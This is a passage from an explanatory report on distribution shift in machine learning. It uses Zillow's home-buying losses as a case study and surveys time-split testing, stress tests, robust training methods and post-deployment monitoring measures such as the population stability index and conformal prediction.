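The number of homes affects the total loss most. Owning 3,000 homes instead of 10,000 reduces the loss by $206 million. This range is realistic, since Zillow's inventory grew by about that many homes in a single quarter. The number of homes multiplies any error in the price, though it cannot create a loss by itself. It is also the assumption that managers control most directly.

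For a single home, the overpayment matters most in this example, followed by price growth. The effect of a delay depends on how prices are changing, which an analysis that changed only one assumption at a time would not show. Three extra months add $54 million to the total loss when prices are flat and $142 million when they fall by 1% a month. If prices rise by 1% a month, the same delay reduces the loss by $33 million, because each home gains more value than it costs to hold.

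Zillow estimated that a 1% fall in expected selling prices at the end of 2021 would have added $17.8 million to its write-downs. The homes it held were worth roughly $4 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost it about $40 million. The write-down figure is probably lower because a write-down counts only the part of a fall that takes a home's value below its cost.

### Forecasts, offers and delays

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (Carlson, 2021) reports that a national home price index rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, its largest increase on record. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes the economist Ali Wolf saying that Covid "broke our models". This is concept drift, since a house with the same features now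 sold for a different price.

Zillow's forecasts were too low in the first half of the year, when prices were rising quickly, so it made more than planned on the homes it sold. Price growth then slowed, and the forecasts were too high. In November, Zillow predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of write-downs for the last quarter, but Zillow (2022) reported only $93 million because homes had sold for more than the company expected. These errors support Barton's explanation, though the last one suggests that the November forecast was too pessimistic.

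Managers' decisions also contributed. In August, executives said on Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that returns were above target and that more sellers were accepting its offers as the company "improved our offer strength". They expected upcoming purchases to bring returns back towards break-even. Returns fell by about 12 percentage points from the second quarter to the fourth, and roughly half of that fall, from 5.8% to zero, was in line with the company's plan. The plan removed the margin that could have absorbed a forecasting error, just as Zillow was buying two and a half times as many homes as in the previous quarter.

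Renovation delays probably did less damage. Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October because it could not repair and resell homes fast enough, and delays pushed some sales into the next quarter. But the homes in stock at the end of September had been there for only 44 days on average. Zillow also expected most further losses to come from homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Repair delays on those homes could not have caused the losses, though the backlog may have led Zillow to expect slower sales.

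The public figures don't show whether the cause was a poor forecast, adverse selection or a deliberate decision to bid high. Zillow could have found out from its own records by checking what happened to the homes whose owners declined its offers. If its estimates were too high for those homes too, the forecast was at fault. If they were accurate for those homes but too high for the ones Zillow bought, adverse selection was the likely cause. If the estimates were accurate for both groups but the offers were higher than the estimates justified, the cause was the managers' bidding policy.

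Barton said that Zillow could probably have fixed its operations and, in most markets, its forecasts. But he objected that the business needed to be perhaps 10 or 20 times larger to be consistently profitable. At 20 times the size, a proportionate write-down would have been about $6 billion, nearly twice Zillow's cash and investments. The decision to close therefore depended on how much the company could afford to lose, and only very reliable forecasts could have changed it.

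### Opendoor in the same market

The market alone did not cause losses on this scale. Zillow's larger rival, Opendoor (2021), had a gross margin of 8.9% in the third quarter of 2021, compared with about −21% for Zillow Offers. Gross margins are a fairer comparison than profits on completed sales because they include write-downs on unsold homes. Opendoor bought 15,181 homes that quarter and ended it with 17,164 in stock.

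The slowdown affected Opendoor too. Its gross margin had been 13.4% in the previous quarter, and it made a net loss of $57 million. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes resold by iBuyers fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. Opendoor's wider margin left it more room for error. Part of the gap between the two companies may also reflect Zillow's pessimism about the prices it would get as it closed the business.

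Opendoor is still buying homes, but it has not shown that the business can make lasting profits. The Real Deal's *Opendoor dismisses third quarter loss, looks ahead to new era* (2025) reports that the company had a net loss of $90 million in the third quarter of 2025 and that its new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, promised to make it profitable by 2027. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) reports that the company cut the time it held homes by 23%, which reduces its exposure to falling prices.

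Opendoor has since expanded again. It bought 149% more homes in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026). Sales had not caught up: StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026) reports revenue of $883 million, down 43.7%, and an operating loss of 16.3% of revenue. The shares fell 13% to $1.56 on 6 November 2026, after the third-quarter results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

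### Whether the predictions changed the prices

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, an effect that the discussion of Zillow's house-price predictions has so far left out. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Ordinary training assumes a fixed data distribution, D, but in performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use, θ, and is written D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model.

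Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 without a published estimate, and each dollar by which an estimate exceeds that figure adds 20 cents to the sale price. An estimate of $315,000 then leads to a sale at $303,000, so the error appears to be $12,000 instead of $15,000. If each extra dollar added a full dollar to the price, every estimate would turn out to be right. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts an older argument that an accurate forecast can still exist, provided the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, but warns that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

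Zillow's public estimates could have affected prices, because buyers and sellers consult them when they negotiate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses these estimates as an example of performative prediction and cites earlier work for the claim that they directly affect sale prices. Zillow's purchases could also have pushed prices up, and its later sales could have pushed them down.

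The evidence that Zillow's own trading affected house prices is weak. iBuyers together had only 1.9% of the market in the third quarter of 2021, although their purchases were concentrated in cities such as Phoenix and Atlanta. In the fourth quarter, Zillow sold far more homes than it had planned and still got better prices than it had expected, so its sales probably did not depress prices much.

Adverse selection is performative only in a broad sense. Zillow's offers affected which homes it bought, and so which of its pricing errors mattered, but an owner's decision to accept an offer did not change the home's value. To measure the narrower effect of Zillow's buying on home prices, researchers could compare price changes in neighbourhoods where it bought many homes with those in similar neighbourhoods where it bought few, before and after it stopped buying.

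## Testing a model before release

A company that buys homes can test its pricing model on a past slowdown before it risks money. With a time split, for example, it can train the model on sales up to the end of 2005 and compare the forecasts with sales in 2006 and 2007, when US prices stopped rising. With a random split of all sales from 2000 to 2007, the model would already have data on the slowdown, because it would train on other homes sold in the same months as the test homes.

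A random split tests a model on the same period its training data covers, so measuring how well the model works after that period requires a time split, which tests it on later data. The two scores can be far apart, as they were for the Android malware detectors in the TESSERACT experiments.

A time split tests a model only on changes that happened after one date. It also keeps the newest cases, which are probably the most similar to future ones, out of the training data. Developers often add those cases back and retrain before release, so the model they release differs slightly from the one they tested.

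### Time splits on photos, hospital records and news

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five datasets, covering six tasks, and split them by time. They trained models on data from the earlier years, such as yearbook portraits of American high-school pupils from before 1970, then tested them on held-back cases from the same years and on cases from later years. Besides ordinary training, they tried 12 methods that might help a model cope with change.

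| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | Best other method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a pupil from a yearbook photo | 98.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Topic of a news story from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
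| Field of a scientific paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially, so neither figure is an estimate for machine learning in general.

Four methods produced the six results in the last column, and none of them beat ordinary training on every task. One of them, elastic weight consolidation, updates a model on each new period while limiting changes to what it learned earlier. It did best on readmissions and scientific papers, but on satellite images it scored 44.0%, ten percentage points below ordinary training. A developer choosing a method before release would not have the later data that shows which method works best.

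Some of the differences may also be due to chance. When ordinary training was repeated for predicting deaths, the results had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the training years and 9 points on the later years. The best method gained less than 9 points.

### Accurate models and steady models

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) studied whether some model designs get worse more slowly than others as their training data ages. They divided yearbook photos, Amazon product reviews and scientific papers into periods. For each period, they trained every model on all the data up to that point and tested it on all the periods, earlier and later. The resulting grid of scores shows how quickly each design gets worse.

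On the photos, the best convolutional networks, which look for small patterns anywhere in an image, fell from about 93% on the last period of their training data to 79% on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images fell from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the designs that fit the training period most closely degrade fastest, because they rely on details that change, such as hairstyles and clothing.

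The small network's accuracy fell less than the convolutional networks' did. This could mislead someone choosing a model, because the convolutional networks were still 17 points more accurate on the later photos. Guessing would get about 50% of these photos right. The convolutional networks lost about a third of their advantage over guessing (14 points of 43), and the small network lost slightly more than a third (7 of 19). The designs had similar accuracy only in years far from the training period, when all of them were close to guessing. A developer who plans to use a model for three years should therefore compare models' accuracy three years after training, rather than how far each score fell.

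Product reviews gave a similar result. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, were the best at predicting star ratings at first. They lost the most accuracy on later reviews but still kept a small lead on average. On scientific papers, most designs started within a point of each other and lost about three points. Steadiness in one field also did not carry over to another. DeBERTa-v3, a language model already trained on general text, lost the least accuracy on reviews but was one of the two models that lost the most on papers.

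Most of the text models used word representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, so a model "trained up to 2010" still depended on much newer text. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that this is why the paper classifiers lost so little. Many time splits today have the same weakness. A test period before the end of a pretrained model's original training data is not a test of the future, so anyone who builds on such a model needs to check when that data ended.

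### Harder data or a failure to adapt

A lower score on later data can mean that the model is out of date or that the task has become harder. Retraining helps only with the first problem. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with a new one trained on the later period. Write A(t, s) for the accuracy of a model trained on period t and tested on period s. Their temporal adaptation score for the next n periods is:

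TAS = average of A(t, t+k) / average of A(t+k, t+k), for k = 1 to n

A score of 100% means that the old model does as well on later data as models trained on that data.

In one test on yearbook photos, a model's accuracy fell from 99% on photos from around 1970 to 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score, which is its accuracy divided by that of models trained on the later photos, was about 90%, so those models must have scored about 86% (77 divided by 0.9). About 13 points of the 22-point drop therefore came from the later photos being harder, and 9 from the model being out of date. It is plausible that the later photos were harder, because portraits of boys and girls became more alike over the decades.

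The method depends on how good the new models are, because comparing an old model with a poor new one makes the old one look better adapted than it is. On satellite images, models trained on a single year scored only about 32% on images from that year, while a Wild-Time model trained on images from 2002 to 2015 scored 58%. The two studies used different test sets, but the gap suggests that the single-year models had too little data.

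Iovine and colleagues also measure how long a model keeps a chosen share of a new model's accuracy, which they call its stability horizon. The horizon averaged 5.1 years for a satellite-image model that they updated each year, but they required only 60% of a new model's accuracy, and most developers would want much more.

All these measures need data from after the training period, so before release a developer can calculate them only for older versions of the model or for past dates. The results are still useful for deciding how often to retrain.

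### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that two models with the same score on held-back data are often not interchangeable, though developers usually assume they are. Training is underspecified when many models can score equally well on the data and an arbitrary choice decides which one the developer gets.

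Two versions of a simple epidemic model can fit the same early data perfectly but predict very different peaks. Suppose each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so they can be used to estimate only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The standard equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 5% at the peak of the second.

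D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other random choices in training. They then tested the copies on normal pictures and on altered versions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that its developers had first trained on 300 million other images. The table shows the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

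| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The best and worst of 50 copies would typically score about half a point apart on normal pictures and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Picking the copy with the best normal score would not help much, because that score was only weakly related to the scores on altered pictures. A copy's score on one kind of alteration was also a poor guide to its score on another.

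The team found similar differences in a medical model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions that scored about the same on ordinary test data. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis, performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart. Some versions evidently relied more than others on when and why staff order tests, the kind of information that made the first Epic sepsis model vulnerable.

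These are stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Separate results for each group, such as accuracy by skin type for a model that identifies skin conditions.
- New test data that differs in a known way, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was not in the training data.
- Pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, to check whether the output changes when it should not. Swapping the side markers on chest X-rays was a test of this kind.

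Withholding the strongest cyclones from a weather model and simulating rare traffic situations have the same purpose.

A stress test result applies only to the copy tested, because another copy with the same design and data may fail. Developers who retrain on all their data after a time split therefore need to repeat the stress tests on the version they will release. Training several copies and choosing among those that pass also helps. This doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary data. A version of the kidney model that the team trained without any time-of-day input did just as well on the ordinary test.

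### The worst mix of known cases

Separate results for each group are useful only if the developer picks the right groups. A model may work well for older patients and for women but badly for older women, and there are too many combinations to check by hand. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead search for the worst group of a given size. The developer chooses a minimum share of the data, α, and calculates the highest average loss over any subpopulation at least that large:

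W(α) = max of the average loss over Q, where P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ and a ≥ α

Here P is the whole population, Q is the subpopulation, α is its share of the population and Q′ is everyone else. The worst subpopulation consists of the cases with the highest expected loss, added in order starting with the highest until they make up the share α.

Suppose a model has error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 18% in five groups of equal size, for an average of 8%. For α = 20%, the worst case is the last group alone, at 18%. For α = 40%, it is the last two groups together, at 14%. If the mix of cases changed so that only those two groups remained, in equal numbers, the model's average error rate would rise from 8% to 14%.

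A developer can also start from the highest acceptable error rate and find how small a subpopulation can be before its error rate might exceed that limit. In this example, if the limit is 12%, any subpopulation making up at least about 53% of the data is within it, but a smaller one may not be.

In practice, the groups are not given in advance, so Li, Namkoong and Xia train a second model to predict the first model's expected loss from attributes that matter, such as age, race or location, and then average the highest predictions. Sorting individual cases by whether the model got them wrong would not help, because the worst 8% would be all the errors.

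They tried this on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. For the 5% of patients on whom the models did worst, the loss was up to six times the average. Four types of model had this problem to about the same degree, so a hospital would gain little by replacing the simplest, a linear regression, with one of the others.

They also tested whether the measure could help a developer choose a model for later use. They compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, with accuracies of 59% to 61% on images up to 2013. Using only those older images, the measure identified the model that later did best. That model, which used a network called CLIP, scored 56% on images from 2016 to 2018, and the others scored 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. This is encouraging, but picking the best of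 four models once could also be luck.

Worst-case reweighting only changes how much each known kind of case counts. It cannot add kinds of cases that are absent from the data, so no reweighting of hospital records from 2019 could produce a patient with Covid-19. The method also keeps the error rate for each kind of case fixed, so it does not cover changes in the correct answer, such as those caused by a revised guideline. It is a good test for covariate shift among familiar cases, but developers need other tests for new kinds of cases and changes in the correct answer.

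### Training for the worst case

Developers can also use the worst case to train a model. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst population within a chosen distance of the data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data itself.

Suppose we compare the model in the example above with a second model whose error rates in the same five groups are 9%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error rate is 8%, against 10.2% for the second. Robust training with α = 20% selects the second because its worst group has an error rate of 12% instead of 18%. If the mix of cases stays the same, the second model makes 2.2 more errors per 100 cases. If the last group grows and the other four shrink equally, the second model makes fewer errors only once that group exceeds about 41% of all cases, about twice its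 original share.

The result therefore depends on how large a change the developer prepares for. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse a version that measures the distance between two populations by how far cases would have to move to turn one into the other. This version can include cases slightly different from any in the data. They prove an upper limit on the extra loss in the new environment. One part of this limit shrinks as the chosen distance r grows, because the set of populations gets closer to the real one or includes it. Another part grows with r, because the model gives up accuracy to prepare for changes that may never happen.

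Choosing r well requires some knowledge of how conditions will change. Li, Mao and colleagues note that training data alone is generally not enough for reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts. They find that robust optimisation works best when the developer knows roughly how large the change will be but not its direction. If the developer knows the direction, as when a company expects demand to rise, but badly underestimates the size, a related method can do better. That method sets a tolerable loss and limits how quickly the loss can grow as conditions change.

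In invariant learning, the developer collects data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and penalises the model for relying on patterns that differ between them. In chest X-rays, signs of lung disease should mean much the same everywhere, while the style of the side markers varies by hospital. The method works only if the unstable patterns vary across the training environments. If every hospital in the training data used the same markers for Covid-19 patients, the penalty would not stop the model from relying on them.

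Both methods have often done badly in fair comparisons. In Wild-Time, a version of distributionally robust optimisation beat ordinary training on only one of the six tasks, predicting deaths in hospital. Invariant risk minimisation, a well-known form of invariant learning, beat ordinary training on two. On satellite images, both were about ten points worse than ordinary training.

Li, Namkoong and Xia's comparison of models on satellite images included one network trained two ways, with ordinary training and with invariant risk minimisation. On the later images, the invariant version was slightly less accurate, at 51% against 53%. But its loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was lower, at 2.94 against 3.50. Its loss was also lower on the older images, so the difference may have little to do with handling change better. Still, a less confident model can be safer if people check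 its low-confidence answers.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a larger comparison on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, using the same data and the same amount of tuning for ordinary training and for eight specialised methods. Each test used a setting absent from the training data, such as a different kitchen or a motor running under different conditions. The last column of the table shows results for a network trained on data from the new setting.

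| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon characters (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions in video clips | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ordinary training "marginal", and they found that no method was best in every test. MBCD, for example, did best in the kitchens but came last on motor faults.

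Their own results are somewhat more favourable than this suggests. MOOSA, which gives the network extra exercises during training, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, beat ordinary training on all four tasks by 1 to 8 points. JAT, a form of invariant learning, trains the network to remove information about which setting its data came from. It also did better on all four tasks, but by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. A developer with similar data could reasonably try MOOSA, but data from the new setting helped far more than any method did, and every method got much worse when an input was missing or distorted.

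The results may be mixed partly because each method suits a particular kind of change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, argue that researchers typically design robust methods around assumptions they have not checked against real data. To make such checks easier, they assembled 172 pairs of populations from eight datasets and compared 45 methods on them.

### Whether more capable models solve the problem

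These failures may mainly affect small, specialised models, and more capable general models may adapt to change much as people do. Some of the evidence above supports this. BiT, the larger image network, kept about two-thirds of its accuracy on pixelated pictures, while ResNet-50 kept about a quarter. The satellite model that did best on later images was based on CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images.

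Stronger evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model in small, game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment when the benchmark launched, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Models therefore became much better at learning unfamiliar rules within eight months.

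Forecasting contests test whether models can cope with a changing world. They are unusually clean time splits because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. In the latest comparison from the forecasting platform Metaculus, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that.

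These results make it hard to argue that AI models can only repeat patterns from their training data. A general model that can search for news and reason about it might have recognised in April 2020 that fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. But both tests leave out several conditions that mattered in the failures described in earlier sections.

Everything in ARC-AGI-3 is visibly new, so the model has a clear reason to explore. In a hospital or on a road, an input can look familiar even though its meaning has changed. Exploring is also harmless in a game, but a taxi cannot safely test the depth of flood water by driving into it. The 30-point difference between the two setups shows that the software around a model can greatly affect performance, so a hospital would need to test the complete system it plans to use.

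Bots in a forecasting contest are told exactly what is uncertain and have time to look for evidence, while Zillow had to decide which uncertainties mattered and also faced adverse selection. Contest scores are averages over many questions, so a tie with professionals does not show how bad the worst forecasts were. The comparison also combined ten bots, and a company that uses only one of them may get worse results.

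Tests closer to real use show that capable models can still fail when information changes, as GPT-5.5 did when it received outdated medical documents. Models pretrained to work on many different tables of data also still perform much worse on some groups than on others. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares them with standard models on five datasets. The standard models scored 72% to 73% on average and 45% to 46% on the worst group, while two pretrained models scored 73% to 74% on average and 46% to 48% on the worst group.

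Many of the systems in these cases are also not general models, and some could not easily be replaced by one. Sepsis software recalculates every patient's score several times an hour, and driving software has to react within a fraction of a second. A general model could still help by reviewing these systems' decisions or reading the news for signs of change, but developers would have to test the combined system too.

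A more direct test of the capability argument would let a model master a task and then change one rule without telling it. Researchers could count the mistakes the model makes before it adjusts, giving more weight to serious ones. They could alter a game halfway through, or use real revisions to medical guidelines and give the model only patients' results as evidence that the old advice no longer works.

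## Monitoring a model when true outcomes arrive late

Tests before release cover only changes that have already happened or that someone thought to simulate. After release, a team has to spot new changes as they occur, and it usually sees the model's inputs long before it learns whether the outputs were right.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model gives 100 borrowers an average 5% chance of defaulting over the next year. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bank should expect about five defaults but has to wait 12 months to count them. Even then, the count is weak evidence, because eight or more borrowers will default about one time in eight if the model is right.

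The first outcomes to arrive can also be misleading. Banks often define a default as three missed payments within 12 months. A default can therefore appear after three months, while a good loan counts as good only after twelve. If the bank looks at its completed cases after six months, all of them are defaults. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which develops a monitoring method for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, proves that its guarantee holds with late outcomes only under certain conditions. One is that the delay is unrelated to the outcome, which is not true of loans. The bank can avoid the problem by comparing loans of the same age, for example by comparing defaults in the first six months of this year's loans with those in the first six months of last year's.

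### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Some true outcomes are never observed, because people act on the prediction and change what happens. Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records show 20 cases among 100 alarms, so the alarm's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If staff respond better and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, the figure falls to 10%. A team that relied on this figure might switch off an alarm that was helping more patients than before.

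Predictions can change the outcomes they predict, which is called performative prediction. Zillow's estimates may have affected house prices in this way. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it can find out for some by approving a small random sample of those it would otherwise reject, though this leads to some extra defaults.

A hospital can't withhold treatment at random from patients it believes are in danger. It can run a new model silently, so that its alarms do not affect care, but doctors will still treat the patients they are worried about. It can also introduce the alarm in some wards before others and compare how many patients die or need intensive care. This measures whether the alarm helps, which matters more than its apparent accuracy.

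### Watching the inputs

While they wait for outcomes, many banks check whether their customers have changed. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides customers into groups, such as income bands, and compares the share in each group with the share when the bank built the model. Write q for a group's original share and p for its current share:

PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

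Suppose two groups each had 50% of customers and now have 70% and 30%. The first group adds 0.2 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, to the PSI, and the second adds −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.102, for a total of about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

The rule of thumb does not account for the number of customers or groups. With 100 customers in ten equal groups, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 customers, the PSI produced by chance would typically be only about 0.001. The PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not the other.

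du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. In the example it is 50% + 30%, or 80%. A manager with no statistical training can understand that figure.

Neither measure uses outcomes, so both can miss a serious failure. Suppose 2% of the first group and 10% of the second used to default, and the model learned this. The rates then reverse while each group keeps its 50% share of customers. The PSI is zero and the overlap is 100%, but the model now ranks the safer group as riskier, and its AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.32.

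Real changes are rarely so neat, but milder versions are common. Higher interest rates can make repayment harder before any change appears in people's application data. The PSI also measures changes in one input at a time, so it can miss new combinations of familiar values, such as the wind and humidity before the Dubai storm.

### Alarms about harmless changes

Unlike the PSI, a two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between two sets of data. It accounts for sample size, but in a large sample even a trivial difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

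In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, low enough to raise an alarm at any usual threshold. That calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples would give about 2.5%, still below the usual 5% threshold. The PSI, by contrast, is only 0.0001.

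Testing many inputs increases the number of false alarms. A team that tests 50 inputs every week at the 5% threshold should expect two or three alarms a week even if nothing has changed. It can set a stricter threshold, but that will not remove alarms about real but unimportant changes. To avoid those, the team needs to decide in advance how large a change would affect its decisions. For example, a bank might ignore changes among applicants it would reject anyway.

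Some alarms are worth investigating even when the customers haven't changed. Suppose a model treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk, and a new lender then checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign. Every customer gains an enquiry, so the model overestimates the risk of some of them. du Pisanie and colleagues class this as an unstable measurement, separate from a change in the population. The best repair is probably to exclude marketing enquiries from the count, which would be quicker than retraining and would leave the rest of the model unchanged.

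### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

A more direct approach is to estimate the model's accuracy on new cases from its confidence. The simplest estimate is its average confidence, but this fails if the model loses its calibration, as models often do when conditions change.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed an alternative called average thresholded confidence. It starts with cases whose outcomes are known. If the model gets 10% of them wrong, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of all these cases fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of new cases fall below 0.7, it estimates that the model is wrong on 25% of them.

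The researchers tested the method on image and text classifiers under many kinds of change. They first calibrated each model on its original data. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for some of the image tests.

| New images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in newly collected photos | 6.0 | 0.8 |
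| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within known classes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Non-living things, new kinds within known classes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence did better in every row, and an average error of one to three points is small enough for the estimates to be useful. But both methods did much worse on new kinds of things. With an average error of 18 points, a model estimated to be 80% accurate could easily be right only 62% of the time.

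### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work without assumptions about how the world has changed. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model diagnoses a bacterial infection whenever a patient has a fever, and 60% of this month's patients have one. Compare two possible worlds:

- In the first, 90% of patients with a fever have the infection, and 10% of the others do. The model is right for 90% of patients.
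- In the second, a new virus is causing most of the fevers. Only 30% of patients with a fever have the bacterial infection, and still 10% of the others. The model is right for 54%.

The patients' recorded data is identical in both worlds, and so are the model's answers and its confidence in them. Any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate in both. Since the true figures are 36 points apart, that estimate must be wrong by at least 18 points in at least one world, no matter how much data without outcomes the method uses.

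Suppose a team has old cases with known outcomes and new inputs without them. It can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases only if its assumptions about the change allow just one possible P(y|x), the chance of each outcome given the inputs. Covariate shift meets this condition if the new inputs all fall within the range of the old ones, because P(y|x) stays the same. Label shift can also meet it, because the team can then use the new inputs to estimate how common each outcome has become. In both cases, the team has to know which kind of shift has happened.

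Suppose a clinic's model predicts infection whenever a patient has a fever. Half of the patients used to have the infection, with fever in 90% of them and in 30% of the others, so 60% of all patients had a fever and the model was right 80% of the time. The share with a fever now drops to 36%, which covariate shift and label shift could explain equally well. Under covariate shift, the model's accuracy has risen to 83%. Under label shift, only 10% of patients now have the infection, and accuracy has fallen to 72%.

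A small number of confirmed outcomes can settle such questions. If doctors in the two-world example tested 50 randomly chosen patients with a fever, they would expect about 45 infections in the first world and 15 in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Where tests are possible, running them is usually a better use of effort than refining an estimate made without outcomes.

### Intervals that widen after mistakes

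Even late outcomes can help adjust the uncertainty reported with each forecast. Conformal prediction does this by turning a single forecast into a range. It takes recent cases with known outcomes, measures how far off each forecast was, and finds the error that 90% of them stayed within. If that error is $20,000, a house forecast to sell for $300,000 gets a range of $280,000 to $320,000. About 90% of such ranges will contain the true price, however poor the model is, provided the new case and the recent ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the market breaks that condition, so the 90% rate is no longer guaranteed.

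Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the range adjust itself. Write α for the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and α_t for the share the method aims at in step t. After each outcome, it updates:

α_t+1 = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly. The table shows three steps with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05.

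| Step | α_t | Share of recent errors the range covers | Outcome | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Outside | 0.100 − 0.045 = 0.055 |
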